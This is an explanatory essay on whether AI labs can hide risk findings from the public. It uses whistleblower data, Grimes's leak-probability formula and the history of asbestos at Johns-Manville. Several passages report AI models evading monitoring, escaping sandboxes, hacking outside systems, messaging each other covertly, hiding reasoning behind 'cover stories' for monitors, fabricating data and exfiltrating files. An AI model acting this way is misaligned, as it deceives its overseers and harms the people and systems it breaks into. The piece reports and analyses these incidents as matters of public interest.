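# Can AI labs keep risk findings secret from the public when their own staff worry about the risks?

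## What a lab might hide, and how staff could bring it out

An AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Labs test their models before selling them and meanwhile use them for their own research and programming, so staff learn what a new model can do, and how it goes wrong, before outsiders can. A risk finding is a fact or result about a product's dangers that the company knows and outsiders do not. The question is whether a lab could keep a serious finding secret when many of the staff who would have to stay quiet worry about AI themselves.

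Some companies in older industries kept risk findings from the public. Johns-Manville, a large American asbestos producer, helped pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory. The laboratory's director, Le Roy Gardner, reported to the company in 1943 that 81.8% of a group of mice exposed to asbestos had cancers. *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995) says Gardner did not have his sponsors' permission to publish. The version of his work that a successor printed in 1951 left out the mouse cancers. Starting in the late 1970s, scientists at the oil company Exxon studied how burning fossil fuels would warm the climate. In later decades, the company's public statements emphasized how uncertain that warming was.

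AI labs may find it harder than other companies to hide risk findings. Some of their people are safety-motivated staff, meaning that they took or keep the job partly to reduce the risks of AI. Researchers also move often between rival labs, and many of them know one another. But other factors make disclosure less likely, including the shares that staff own, the secrecy contracts they sign, the lab's choice of whom to hire, and restricted access, which means limiting information to those who need it for their work.

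### What insiders see first

In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that labs hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The most obvious example is the result of a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Until the model is released, only the lab and any outside testers it invites can run such a test.

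Other findings concern how models behave. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed guardrails, hijacked websites, tried to avoid monitoring or broken out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a lab tests them. Many of these cases had not become public. But labs run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. Some of the tests also resembled red-teaming, where testers try to make the model misbehave, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the labs. The cases include some serious risk findings and many unimportant ones, and for now mostly insiders decide which are serious.

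At first, very few people may know about an incident. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic kill switch failed and the run went on for two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. During those hours, presumably only the staff on duty knew that the kill switch had failed. The people affected by a security breach can wait far longer to hear about it. OpenAI's agents had also broken into a Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and OpenAI told the agency that runs it 84 days later. That count seems to start at the breach itself, so OpenAI may not have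 known about the breach for part of that time.

The gap between what insiders and outsiders know could widen. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), labs already use some systems internally for a long time before release and may have strong reasons never to release the most advanced ones. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer on this point in the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and a fifth expected public release. Participants also named pressures against keeping models in-house, including the money to be made from selling access, a culture of boasting, and leaks by insiders. By November, people inside the labs were debating the question too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more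 than two dozen people familiar with the debate, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and disagreement over whether to release such models at all.

Once the public can use a model, outside researchers can find many of its dangers themselves. If the lab never releases the model, they depend on what the lab, its staff or its invited testers tell them.

A lab may also have good reasons to withhold information. An overseer of internal systems would need to see how the lab uses them, how they scored in evaluations and what incidents occurred, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) acknowledges that this material contains legitimate trade secrets. A lab could therefore cite trade secrets whether it was protecting its research or hiding something.

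### Five steps from a finding to public knowledge

For staff to bring a risk finding out, five things have to happen in order:

1. Someone learns it.
2. That person judges that it matters.
3. The person is willing and able to speak.
4. The finding reaches an outsider, with evidence.
5. Outsiders believe it and act on it.

Suppose an employee has a 70% chance of getting past each step, given the one before. The chance of getting past all five is then about 17% (0.7⁵). So an employee can be fairly willing to speak out and still leave most findings undisclosed.

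Restricting access to a finding mainly limits who learns it. If a lab shows a test result to only six people, it doesn't matter whether anyone else would feel obliged to disclose it, and hiring determines who those six are. Professional networks make this restriction harder to maintain, because people talk to friends on other teams and at other labs. Enough talk produces an open secret, a fact widely known inside a professional community but not published. People can also fail to learn of a risk when nobody is hiding it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an outside AI company, while trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's own investigation found that the models had been leaving each other messages since May, and apparently nobody had understood what that meant in time to prevent the attack.

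Whether people think a result matters depends partly on their temperament. Mills reported in September that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face hack as a one-off, while other executives and safety researchers doubt that labs can prevent all such behaviour. Safety-motivated staff are more likely to read an odd log as a sign of something worse, and a lab that hires people who share its management's outlook will have fewer staff who read logs that way. But staff who take a danger seriously do not always speak up. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said staff there understand the risks well and are "locked in a race to get there first".

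Most of the forces affect whether staff are willing to speak. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) collects 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. (A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.) At least 87% of the whistleblowers had apparently moral reasons. Their organisations or others retaliated against 57–67% of them, and speaking harmed the careers of 43–57%. The figure for moral reasons is encouraging for anyone who hopes safety-motivated staff will speak up, but it covers only people who did, so we can't tell from it how many colleagues had the same scruples and kept quiet.

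Money gives staff a reason to stay quiet. Labs pay partly in shares, which employees come to own on a schedule called vesting. In a private company, staff may then have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale to investors, before they can sell them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research on how people act dishonestly as a group when rewards are collective, and a lab's rising market value could be such a reward. Contracts add a legal threat. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing a company's confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with public facts. Being able to change jobs probably makes it easier to speak up, because a researcher whom a rival would hire next week has less to lose from dismissal. But a researcher who hopes for that rival's offer may not want a reputation for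 leaking.

An employee who wants to get a finding out with evidence can find a trusted outsider through their networks, but restricted access leaves a short list of suspects, and contracts make handing over a document riskier than talking. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI's investigators, looking for the source of a leak, asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI fired all three. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and OpenAI says it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive material and "not for raising safety concerns". Tomek Korbak, one of the three, says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If he is right, the inquiry has made it harder for people who had nothing to do with the leak to get evidence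 out.

Once staff disclose a finding, outsiders have to believe it. In early September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it stronger and revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and readers without access to the model could not tell who was right. Networks help here too, because a reporter who can call twenty people in the same field can check one account against the others. Even a disclosure that is believed may not lead to action. After the November story, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that a congressman asked for the public to hear from the employees directly and a senator called delay indefensible. These demands came quickly, but neither changes what a lab is allowed to do.

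### Four routes, and the difference between a warning and a finding

Information about risk leaves a lab by four routes. An invented case shows how they differ. A lab tests an unreleased model 1,000 times, and in 40 of the tests the model switches off the log that records its actions.

- Approved publication: the lab prints "40 of 1,000" in the model's system card, a document about a model's testing and behaviour that labs publish.
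- Public resignation: a researcher quits and writes online that the lab is not ready for the systems it is building.
- Leak, an unauthorised release of a fact or document to the press, a rival or the public: an engineer sends the test records to a newspaper.
- Report to an authority: an engineer gives the same records to a regulator, which may question the lab and may tell the public nothing.

The researcher who resigned has said something true and possibly brave, but nobody outside the lab has heard about the 40 runs. That post is a warning, meaning a public statement of opinion about danger that reveals no new fact. Outsiders cannot check it, and the lab can respond with another opinion.

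Warnings from lab staff also tend to repeat what people already know. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science (making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* notes that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, so staff who say the company believes in such risks are not exposing a secret.

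Staff warnings and risk findings sometimes overlap. Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is closer to a fact about the company than to an opinion. The people who spoke to Mills for the November story warned that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. They also described internal models that hide their reasoning, or write a "cover story" version of it for human monitors. That is a risk finding in outline, but the story includes no test record, rate or model name that would let an outsider check it.

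A non-disparagement clause can stop staff from warning about risks, while a non-disclosure agreement is meant to keep findings confidential. If a lab drops its non-disparagement clauses, as critics have asked, its staff are free to warn, but its confidential test results are as well protected as before.

Staff can publish real risk findings with the lab's approval. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of an adversarial test whose task was impossible without escaping. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI described six cases of what it called "unexpected or concerning behavior". According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), models in these cases had covered up mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet without permission. The weakness of this route is that the lab chooses the cases, the wording and usually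 the date.

One person can use more than one route. Saunders (2024) told a US Senate hearing that he resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that labs would make responsible decisions by themselves. He had also signed the 2024 letter, which proposes that staff first take their concerns through an anonymous process to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert body, and that they stay free to go to the public for as long as no such process exists. Legal protection for staff who report to the government is uneven. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is unclear whether any statute would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face hack and told the government, because protection for private-sector workers mostly covers reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing.

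### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence that staff limit secrecy would be a case where they disclosed a documented finding before the lab meant to publish it or against the lab's wishes. A resignation post that draws ten million readers would not qualify unless it contained such a finding. A disclosure by the injured party would not qualify either. For example, the public learned of the breach in Australia from the country's prime minister, so that disclosure is not evidence of how OpenAI's staff behave.

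Staff might also limit secrecy without leaking anything, if executives publish bad results because they expect them to get out. Wiblin makes a related claim in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, that labs are scared their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He is campaigning for more of this pressure, which is a reason to discount his confidence in it somewhat. The pressure could still reduce secrecy more than all the leaks together, but its effect is very hard to observe, since a lab that publishes out of fear looks the same from outside as one that publishes on principle. Internal messages in which executives weigh the risk of a leak would reveal the motive in a particular case.

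Counting leaks can't show whether labs can keep findings secret, because the count leaves out the findings that stayed secret. If ten findings leaked, the public couldn't tell whether the labs had twelve serious findings or a thousand. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem in their data, which include only cases where someone reported successfully; wrongdoing that nobody reports often never becomes public. Even the successful cases were slow. At least 67% of the whistleblowers made a first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and half of those first reports went to someone inside the organization. Continuing wrongdoing lasted a median of three years in the 19 cases with a known end date, and in two of them it lasted 26 and 38 years.

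Evidence that an industry hid its findings can take decades to come out, as it did with asbestos. Nearly half a century after Gardner's report on the mice, Lilienfeld (1991) concluded in *The silence* that the industry had developed and "then suppressed" information on asbestos and cancer. Schepers received Gardner's handwritten notes through a court order. Someone counting leaks in 1950 would have found very few, and could have taken that as a sign that there was little to leak.

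A better test is to compare what staff have disclosed with what a fuller search of the same lab's files later finds, in a lawsuit, a government inspection or an outside audit. Some audits have begun. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems, though staff are not allowed to share some categories of information with them, including model architectures. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

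## How the chance of a leak depends on who knows

Without auditing a lab's files, an outsider can roughly estimate how long a secret will last from the number of people who know it and the chance that each of them talks. Grimes (2016) turned this idea into a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, by estimating how long everyone involved could have kept quiet. The same formula applies to a lab with a bad test result, although far fewer people would have to keep quiet.

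### The formula and its correction

Suppose N people know a secret and each has the same small chance p of exposing it in any given year. One person stays quiet for the year with probability 1 − p. If they all decide independently, all N stay quiet with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one of them talks is:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Grimes uses φ as a yearly rate and assumes that leaks arrive at random moments, like cars at a traffic light. The chance L that the secret has come out by time t is then:

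L = 1 − exp(−∫φ dt), with the integral running from 0 to t

The integral adds up the rate over the years. If the same number of people know throughout, it is simply φ × t.

This is the corrected version. The original paper multiplied t by the rate at time t even when N was changing, as if the people who knew at the end had been the only ones who ever knew. In one of its examples, 5,000 people share a secret and their number halves every ten years. The calculated chance of exposure rises to 12% after 14 years and then falls, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* three days after publication, and Grimes accepted the point the same day.

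Grimes (2016) gave the integral form that March in *Correction* and said his conclusions still stood because they all assumed a constant number of people. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, agreed that the error barely changed the results, but only because the formula predicted that the secrets would come out before many of the people involved had died. The correction matters more for a lab because staff come and go.

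A smaller oddity is that the formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even if everyone is certain to talk, because φ is a probability and can't go above 1. The simpler form L = 1 − exp(−pNt) avoids this limit and gives nearly the same answer when pN is small. Here Nt is the number of person-years of knowledge, so 200 people who know something for two years make 400 person-years.

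### Three secrets that came out

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that spied on internet users. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unreliable forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and calculated the smallest p that would make this true. The last column below applies each p to 200 people over two years.

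| Case | People counted | Years | p per million, per year | Chance of a leak, 200 people over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 0.16% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 0.17% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 | 9.3% |

p counts only the leaks that end a secret, and most gossip doesn't, so Robbins is a little unfair to cite gossip as evidence that people aren't this discreet. But Robbins also pointed out, in the comments under nmrqip's post, that the FBI figure is 60 times the PRISM figure and that three cases are very few. The paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were "an improvement on the current number of estimates (i.e., none)" and that Grimes had used the lowest of them. Another commenter, Richard Tol, still thought there were too few observations to support any conclusion. Using the lowest estimate is a reasonable way to argue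 against a plot that needs 400,000 people, since even then the plot soon fails. It doesn't help much with a lab, where the chance of a leak could be 0.16% or 9.3% depending on which case the lab resembles.

### Two hundred people in a lab

The lab figures that follow are illustrations. Nobody has measured them.

Suppose 200 people at a lab know about a bad test result for two years. At the PRISM rate, pNt is 0.00000409 × 200 × 2, or about 0.0016, which gives the 0.16% chance of a leak in the table. At the FBI rate, pNt is 0.098, which gives a 9.3% chance. Smaller groups look even safer. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross applied the formula to 100 people at the PRISM rate and got only about a 4% chance of exposure in 100 years.

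These calculations give everyone the same p, which is surely wrong for a lab. When people differ, their individual rates add up. If ten of the 200 each have a 2% chance per year of exposing the result, and the other 190 stay at the PRISM rate, then over two years the ten contribute 10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.4 and the 190 contribute less than 0.002. The chance of a leak rises to about 33%. Telling about 49,000 more people at the PRISM rate, or about 800 more at the FBI rate, would have the same effect.

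The result depends heavily on the 2% figure. If each of the ten had a 0.2% chance instead, the total would fall to about 4%. Still, people probably differ widely in their willingness to leak. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases that Beri and Baker collected worked for the organization at fault, and only 13% sought anonymity. People who will accuse their own employer under their own name are probably rare, and a few of them can add more to the chance of a leak than everyone else who knows. How much a lab gains by telling fewer people therefore depends on whom it leaves out. Halving the list at random would leave about five of the ten and an 18% chance of a leak, while removing just those ten would bring the chance back to about 0.16%.

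Turnover adds to the number who know, because people who leave don't forget. Suppose 20% of the 200 posts change hands each year and the lab tells every replacement. Over two years, the number who know grows from 200 to 280, which gives 480 person-years of knowledge instead of 400. If one newcomer in 20 is as willing to talk as the original ten, the chance of a leak rises from 33% to about 38%. This increase is modest, but the effect grows with time. Over ten years, turnover at this pace would double the person-years, from 2,000 to 4,000.

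Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, similarly let N grow as more researchers began to study the virus. Both calculations assume that p stays fixed. But p may change when someone leaves a lab, since they can no longer lose their job but may still have shares or a contract to worry about.

### Which way the errors push

Grimes fitted p only to secrets that came out. Ross points out that groups whose secrets never come out may punish leakers more harshly or be more careful about whom they tell, so the fitted p is probably too high for secrets in general. The error could be large. Suppose 100 secrets are each shared by 500 people for six years, and five come out at the end. That is five leaks in 300,000 person-years, or about 17 per million. Applying Grimes's method to only the five exposed secrets would give 245 per million. Grimes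 concedes that using exposed cases may bias p upward, but he thinks his other choices were cautious enough that the true p is usually higher than his estimate.

He may be right, because his headcounts make p much lower. The 30,000 people for PRISM are the NSA's entire staff. The 6,700 for Tuskegee are a recent count of officers across the whole Public Health Service, and the 500 are a modern figure for the FBI's forensic staff, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the center of the scandal. Counting people who didn't know the secret makes each person who did seem less likely to leak it than they were. Robbins thinks that only hundreds of people, or even tens, may have known about PRISM. With 300, p would be about 409 per million, a hundred times higher. With 28 people in the FBI case, p would be about 0.44% a year, and a secret among 200 people would have an 83% chance of leaking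 within two years, though 28 is probably too low because Whitehurst exposed more than the hair analysis. The three institutions may also be a poor guide to a lab, because Robbins notes that two of them work in security or law enforcement, where secrecy is part of the job and breaking it has serious consequences. This would also make p too low for a lab.

Grimes defends his large headcounts by arguing that a small group can't keep a scientific fraud secret, because other scientists check its claims and would have to join the cover-up. This is a good argument about climate data, which thousands of people can examine, but it doesn't apply to a test that outsiders can't run because the model is unreleased. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, gives an example closer to an AI lab. If a group of scientists at Merck found a cure for cancer and management suppressed it, there is no reason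 why everyone at Merck would have to know.

Hagen also objects to the 25 years Grimes uses for Tuskegee. Grimes counts from 1947, arguing that the study became unethical once doctors had penicillin to treat syphilis, but the researchers had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers p from 4.2 to 2.6 per million. Hagen also argues that if 6,700 people could keep this secret for 40 years, the case refutes the claim that large conspiracies quickly fail. That seems too strong, because at Grimes's lowest p, his formula gives a secret of that size about one chance in three of lasting 40 years, so a single long-lived case is not very surprising.

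With errors this large in both directions, the formula can't reliably estimate the chance that a particular lab's secret will get out. The comparison between the willing ten and everyone else is more reliable, since it depends on how much more willing they are than their colleagues. But it also assumes that the ten decide independently, and Ross gives two reasons to doubt that people do. Members of a group can threaten one another into silence, which makes their choices move together and lowers the chance that at least one of them talks. If the ten willing staff either all speak or all stay quiet, the chance of a leak over two years is about 4% instead of 33%. The second reason is that someone who has kept a secret for years will probably go on keeping it. The formula therefore overstates the chance of a leak in later years, because the people most likely to talk have already done so. Colleagues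 can also encourage each other to speak, which would raise p.

Finally, Hagen shows that one leak is often not enough to end a secret, although Grimes assumes it is. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. Little changed until Snowden produced proof. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, and a group that included another Public Health Service employee, Bill Jenkins, sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* without result. The Tuskegee researchers had even been publishing their work in medical journals, with little effect. Open publication also did little to change what Exxon told the public about the climate.

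Grimes estimated p from leaks that succeeded, so his rates exclude failed attempts. The hypothetical 2% rate includes them, unless it means the chance of a leak that outsiders believe. If each of the ten staff has a 2% chance per year of leaking the test result, and only one leak in four comes with enough evidence to convince outsiders, the chance that the public learns of the result within two years falls from 33% to about 10%.

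## Why Johns-Manville's doctors did not go public

Lawsuits forced the release of many of the asbestos industry's letters and laboratory notes, which show how one risk finding passed from person to person. Between 1943 and 1954, at least ten doctors and lawyers learned that the Saranac Laboratory had seen tumours in mice exposed to asbestos. None of them published the finding at the time, though at least two of the doctors wanted it published.

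### Who owned Gardner's results

Johns-Manville had helped fund the laboratory, in upstate New York, since 1929. In 1936 the company's chief lawyer, Vandiver Brown, organised a new funding contract with a clause on who controlled publication, according to *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, a podcast sponsored by a law firm for asbestos victims. The firm has an interest in the case, but this account is consistent with what Gerrit Schepers, who later directed the laboratory, wrote about Le Roy Gardner's lack of permission to publish.

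Schepers describes Gardner's task as warning the sponsors as soon as a dust harmed the animals. Gardner was doing that paid work when he wrote to Johns-Manville about the tumours in 1943. According to the podcast, he also seems to have advised leaving cancer out of his report for the time being, and he wanted to run a better experiment first. He asked the National Cancer Institute for $10,000, but its committee turned him down in January 1944. He died in late 1946 with a long manuscript on asbestos unpublished.

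The laboratory's temporary head sent the manuscript to Kenneth Lynch, a pathologist who had co-written one of the first American reports of lung cancer in an asbestos worker. Lynch recommended publishing it unchanged, and the laboratory's board had set aside money to print it as a memorial. Keasbey & Mattison's *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948) is a letter to Brown from one of the sponsors, commenting on a draft report. It calls the report confidential and "the property of those who advanced the funds", describes the tumour experiments as "inconclusive", and asks for the whole paragraph on tumours to be removed. According to the podcast, nine companies then voted unanimously to delete every reference to cancer.

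Arthur Vorwald, Gardner's successor, wrote *Experimental Studies of Asbestosis* with Thomas Durkan and Philip Pratt. He had a typescript by June 1950, and the report came out in 1951 without the mouse cancers.

### What the company doctors knew

Schepers first came to Saranac in 1949, when South Africa's government wanted to know whether chrysotile, the most widely used kind of asbestos, caused cancer. Vorwald told him that the laboratory had done no cancer research on it and needed none. But Schepers found slides of the mice in Gardner's files. He also found records of 11 cancers in Quebec asbestos workers, including two cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

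He then visited Quebec and met Kenneth Smith, who ran Johns-Manville's clinic there, and Paul Cartier, who ran another company's. They knew of six lung cancers among about 6,000 current workers and did not think asbestos was to blame. They had never heard of the 11 cases at Saranac. Ivan Sabourin, the chief lawyer of the Quebec mine owners' association, had carried the records to Gardner in confidence and was collecting cases among men who had left the mines, but he did not know about the mice. Apparently nobody in Quebec had put the evidence together until he did so on his visit.

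When Schepers returned to Saranac, the mouse slides had disappeared from the files. Vorwald said he had been reprimanded for letting "a foreigner" see sensitive data, and he rebuked Schepers for talking about it. Schepers says he then kept quiet while in the United States. Brown later asked him to withdraw his university thesis, which was also his report to the South African government. Schepers had already mailed it, so Brown flew to South Africa to get it back, which made officials there more curious. Schepers recalled these conversations more than 40 years later, in an article defending Gardner, so the details may be less reliable than those in the letters.

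Smith soon shared some of what he knew with other doctors, in a report that mentioned the 11 cancers but not the six he already knew about. Schepers thinks Smith was trying to get ahead of a disclosure from South Africa, but that is a guess. *Report of Barry I. Castleman*, which Castleman wrote in 2020 as an expert for a plaintiff, lists 1952 journal articles linking asbestos and cancer whose authors include a Smith and a Cartier, presumably the same two men.

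Smith was less open with the workers. In a 1949 memo, he advised against telling men whose X-rays showed early lung changes about their condition. *The Paper Trail*, an episode of the same podcast, quotes the reason he gave at the end of the memo for not telling a man: "the company can benefit by his many years of experience". Smith became Johns-Manville's medical director in 1952 and stayed until 1966.

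*Asbestos* (Kotelchuck, 1975), an article in the activist magazine *Science for the People*, reports that Johns-Manville's medical staff refused to tell workers the results of their physical examinations. It gives the example of Joseph Kiewleski, whom the company moved from a machinist's job to a janitor's after an examination without telling him why. Years later his own doctor told him that the company had moved him to get him away from the dust.

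Meanwhile, the laboratory had finally run the larger mouse experiment that Gardner designed. After 14 months, 9.5% of 179 mice breathing chrysotile had lung tumours, compared with 5.5% of 181 unexposed mice. By the time all the mice had died, the exposed group's tumour rate was 5.7 times the unexposed group's. Schepers, who had succeeded Vorwald as director, took Vorwald the figures and urged him to publish them, since he had left the laboratory and the sponsors' contract no longer bound him. Vorwald never published them. Schepers gave the results to the sponsors, but the laboratory did not publish them either.

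### What kept them quiet

Few people knew enough to disclose much. Smith and Cartier couldn't have disclosed the mouse tumours before 1949 because nobody had told them. The two researchers who published a study of lung cancer in Quebec miners for the mine owners in 1958 probably didn't know that Saranac had more than 70 other cases. These people's lack of knowledge is well documented, but it is less clear that anyone planned it. Part of the gap came from an ordinary division of work in which clinic doctors looked after current employees and a lawyer dealt with compensation claims. An AI lab could end up with the same gap if one team tests a model, another investigates incidents and nobody outside management sees both sets of results.

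The sponsors' ownership of the data is also well documented and explains why Gardner could not simply publish his findings, but it doesn't explain why Vorwald stayed silent after he left. Schepers points out that Vorwald worked for almost three decades as an expert witness for asbestos companies defending lawsuits, and that publishing would have hurt his clients. Money is a plausible motive, but Schepers cites no statement from Vorwald confirming this. The evidence about management's motives is more direct. In 1984 Charles Roemer, a former employee of the asbestos company Unarco, testified about a meeting in the early 1940s. He said he had asked Brown whether Johns-Manville would let sick men work until they died, and Brown had answered, "Yes. We save a lot of money that way." Roemer was recalling a conversation from about 40 years earlier, but he was under oath.

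Professional habits mattered too. Doctors who wrote about asbestos usually appealed to the industry for help, and Kotelchuck blames an idea of professionalism that discouraged them from speaking to workers. Workers at Johns-Manville's New Jersey plant told him that none of the doctors who had published on asbestos had contacted them before the 1960s, which suggests that the habit extended well beyond the company's own doctors.

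Some doctors at other companies were more open until managers stopped them. In 1948 a committee of oil company doctors began sending reviews of hazardous substances to medical schools and state health departments. Castleman writes that managers worried this could lead to regulation and decided in 1949 that the doctors would need their superiors' permission. These doctors had thought it normal to share what they knew, so professional habits can't fully explain why Johns-Manville's doctors kept quiet.

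The last possible cause is that a doctor who wanted to speak had no one safe to tell. Medical journals and newspapers were already printing warnings about asbestos, so outlets existed, but the people a junior doctor would naturally turn to had ties to the industry. Schepers complained about the secrecy to his professor, Anthony Lanza, during an oral examination at New York University, and Lanza responded by taking him to see Brown. Lanza had earlier run a study of asbestos workers for the insurer Metropolitan Life at the industry's request, and he later became vice president of the board of the foundation that ran Saranac.

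It is much harder to say whether better legal protection would have helped. Schepers describes pressure and embarrassment but no threat to sue him, and neither he nor the others left a statement that fear of the law kept them quiet. Most of the protections whistleblowers have today came later, so their absence may have mattered without anyone thinking to mention it.

Schepers and Lynch are the most worrying examples for anyone relying on safety-motivated staff at AI labs. Both took the cancers seriously and urged Vorwald and the laboratory to publish the results. When that failed, neither took the mouse data to the public. Lynch started his own mouse experiments instead. He was also a consultant to Raybestos, another sponsor, though there is no evidence that this is why he held back.

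### How much was really a secret

Gardner's evidence was weaker than the figure of 81.8% suggests. The group had only 11 mice, and he counted nine of them as having tumours. In his notes, he described several of the nine as having adenomas, which are benign. One mouse clearly had a cancer that had spread to its liver and spleen. Another had tumours scattered through its abdomen, and Gardner put a question mark after his diagnosis of a third mouse. He estimated that tumours were six times as common in this group as in mice of the same kind in the laboratory's other experiments, but he did not run a control group at the same time.

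Philip Enterline argued in a 1993 letter to a journal that Gardner had probably seen only benign tumours of a kind that mice get anyway. He also took Gardner's request for money to repeat the work as a sign that Gardner didn't trust the result. Schepers replied that Gardner was a cautious pathologist who had called some of the tumours malignant, and that scientists often repeat experiments they believe in. Schepers is right about repeating experiments. The notes support his claim about malignant tumours for one mouse and perhaps a few others, but nobody can check because the slides are gone. Keasbey & Mattison could therefore fairly call the result "inconclusive" in 1948, but that was a poor reason for deleting the paragraph, because the report could have said so. By 1954 the sponsors had a much larger experiment with a proper control group, and its result also stayed unpublished.

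Much of the wider danger was already public. By 1932 there were at least 60 publications on asbestosis, the lung scarring that asbestos causes, and by 1950 more than 80 articles and abstracts had mentioned lung cancer, by Castleman's count. The *New York Times* mentioned the cancer risk in January 1948. A result similar to the mouse result had also been published. *Asbestosis and Cancer of the Lung*, a 1949 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, described a German experiment in which 20% of the surviving mice developed lung cancers of a type that mice don't normally get. It also gave British figures showing cancer of the lung or its lining in 31 of 235 people who had died with asbestosis.

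So the companies hid evidence that would have made it harder to doubt that asbestos caused cancer, but not the idea that it might. The evidence included results from the laboratory they had chosen and cases among their own workers. Egilman makes a similar point about histories that rely only on published papers, which leave out confidential studies that the companies had commissioned and outside doctors couldn't read.

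*Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* goes further, arguing that there was never a legitimate scientific debate about asbestos and cancer. This claim is hard to judge because the withheld results would have changed the debate. According to Kotelchuck, the industry used a paper by Vorwald and a colleague as proof that asbestos did not cause lung cancer, though Schepers says the paper was about silica dust.

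Outside scientists could still expose mice to asbestos or count deaths among workers, whereas they can't test an AI lab's unreleased model.

### How the papers came out

The public learned how dangerous asbestos was before it learned what the companies had known. Johns-Manville and its competitors controlled the personnel records that a large study of their workers would have needed. Irving Selikoff, a doctor at Mount Sinai in New York, used the records of the insulation workers' union instead, so he did not need anyone at Johns-Manville to leak anything. In 1964 he and his colleagues reported 45 deaths from lung cancer in a group where they would have expected six or seven.

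Sick workers and their families were already suing, but Johns-Manville usually settled out of court, for an average of about $10,000 in the mid-1960s. Settling probably helped keep the company's files secret, since plaintiffs' lawyers have less time to demand documents when a case ends early. As late as 1975, Kotelchuck, a fierce critic of the industry, dismissed the Saranac experiments as poor work and apparently did not know that they had found tumours.

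Over the following years, lawyers for the victims obtained more of the record. They questioned Smith under oath in 1976, and later plaintiffs tried to use parts of his testimony to show what the company had known, according to a court ruling on the legal database Leagle. Other lawyers subpoenaed company files and found Saranac's reports. The Keasbey & Mattison letter survives as a plaintiff's exhibit. In 1982 Johns-Manville, by then called Manville, filed for bankruptcy because of the lawsuits, even though its business was still profitable, as Epstein notes in *Manville*.

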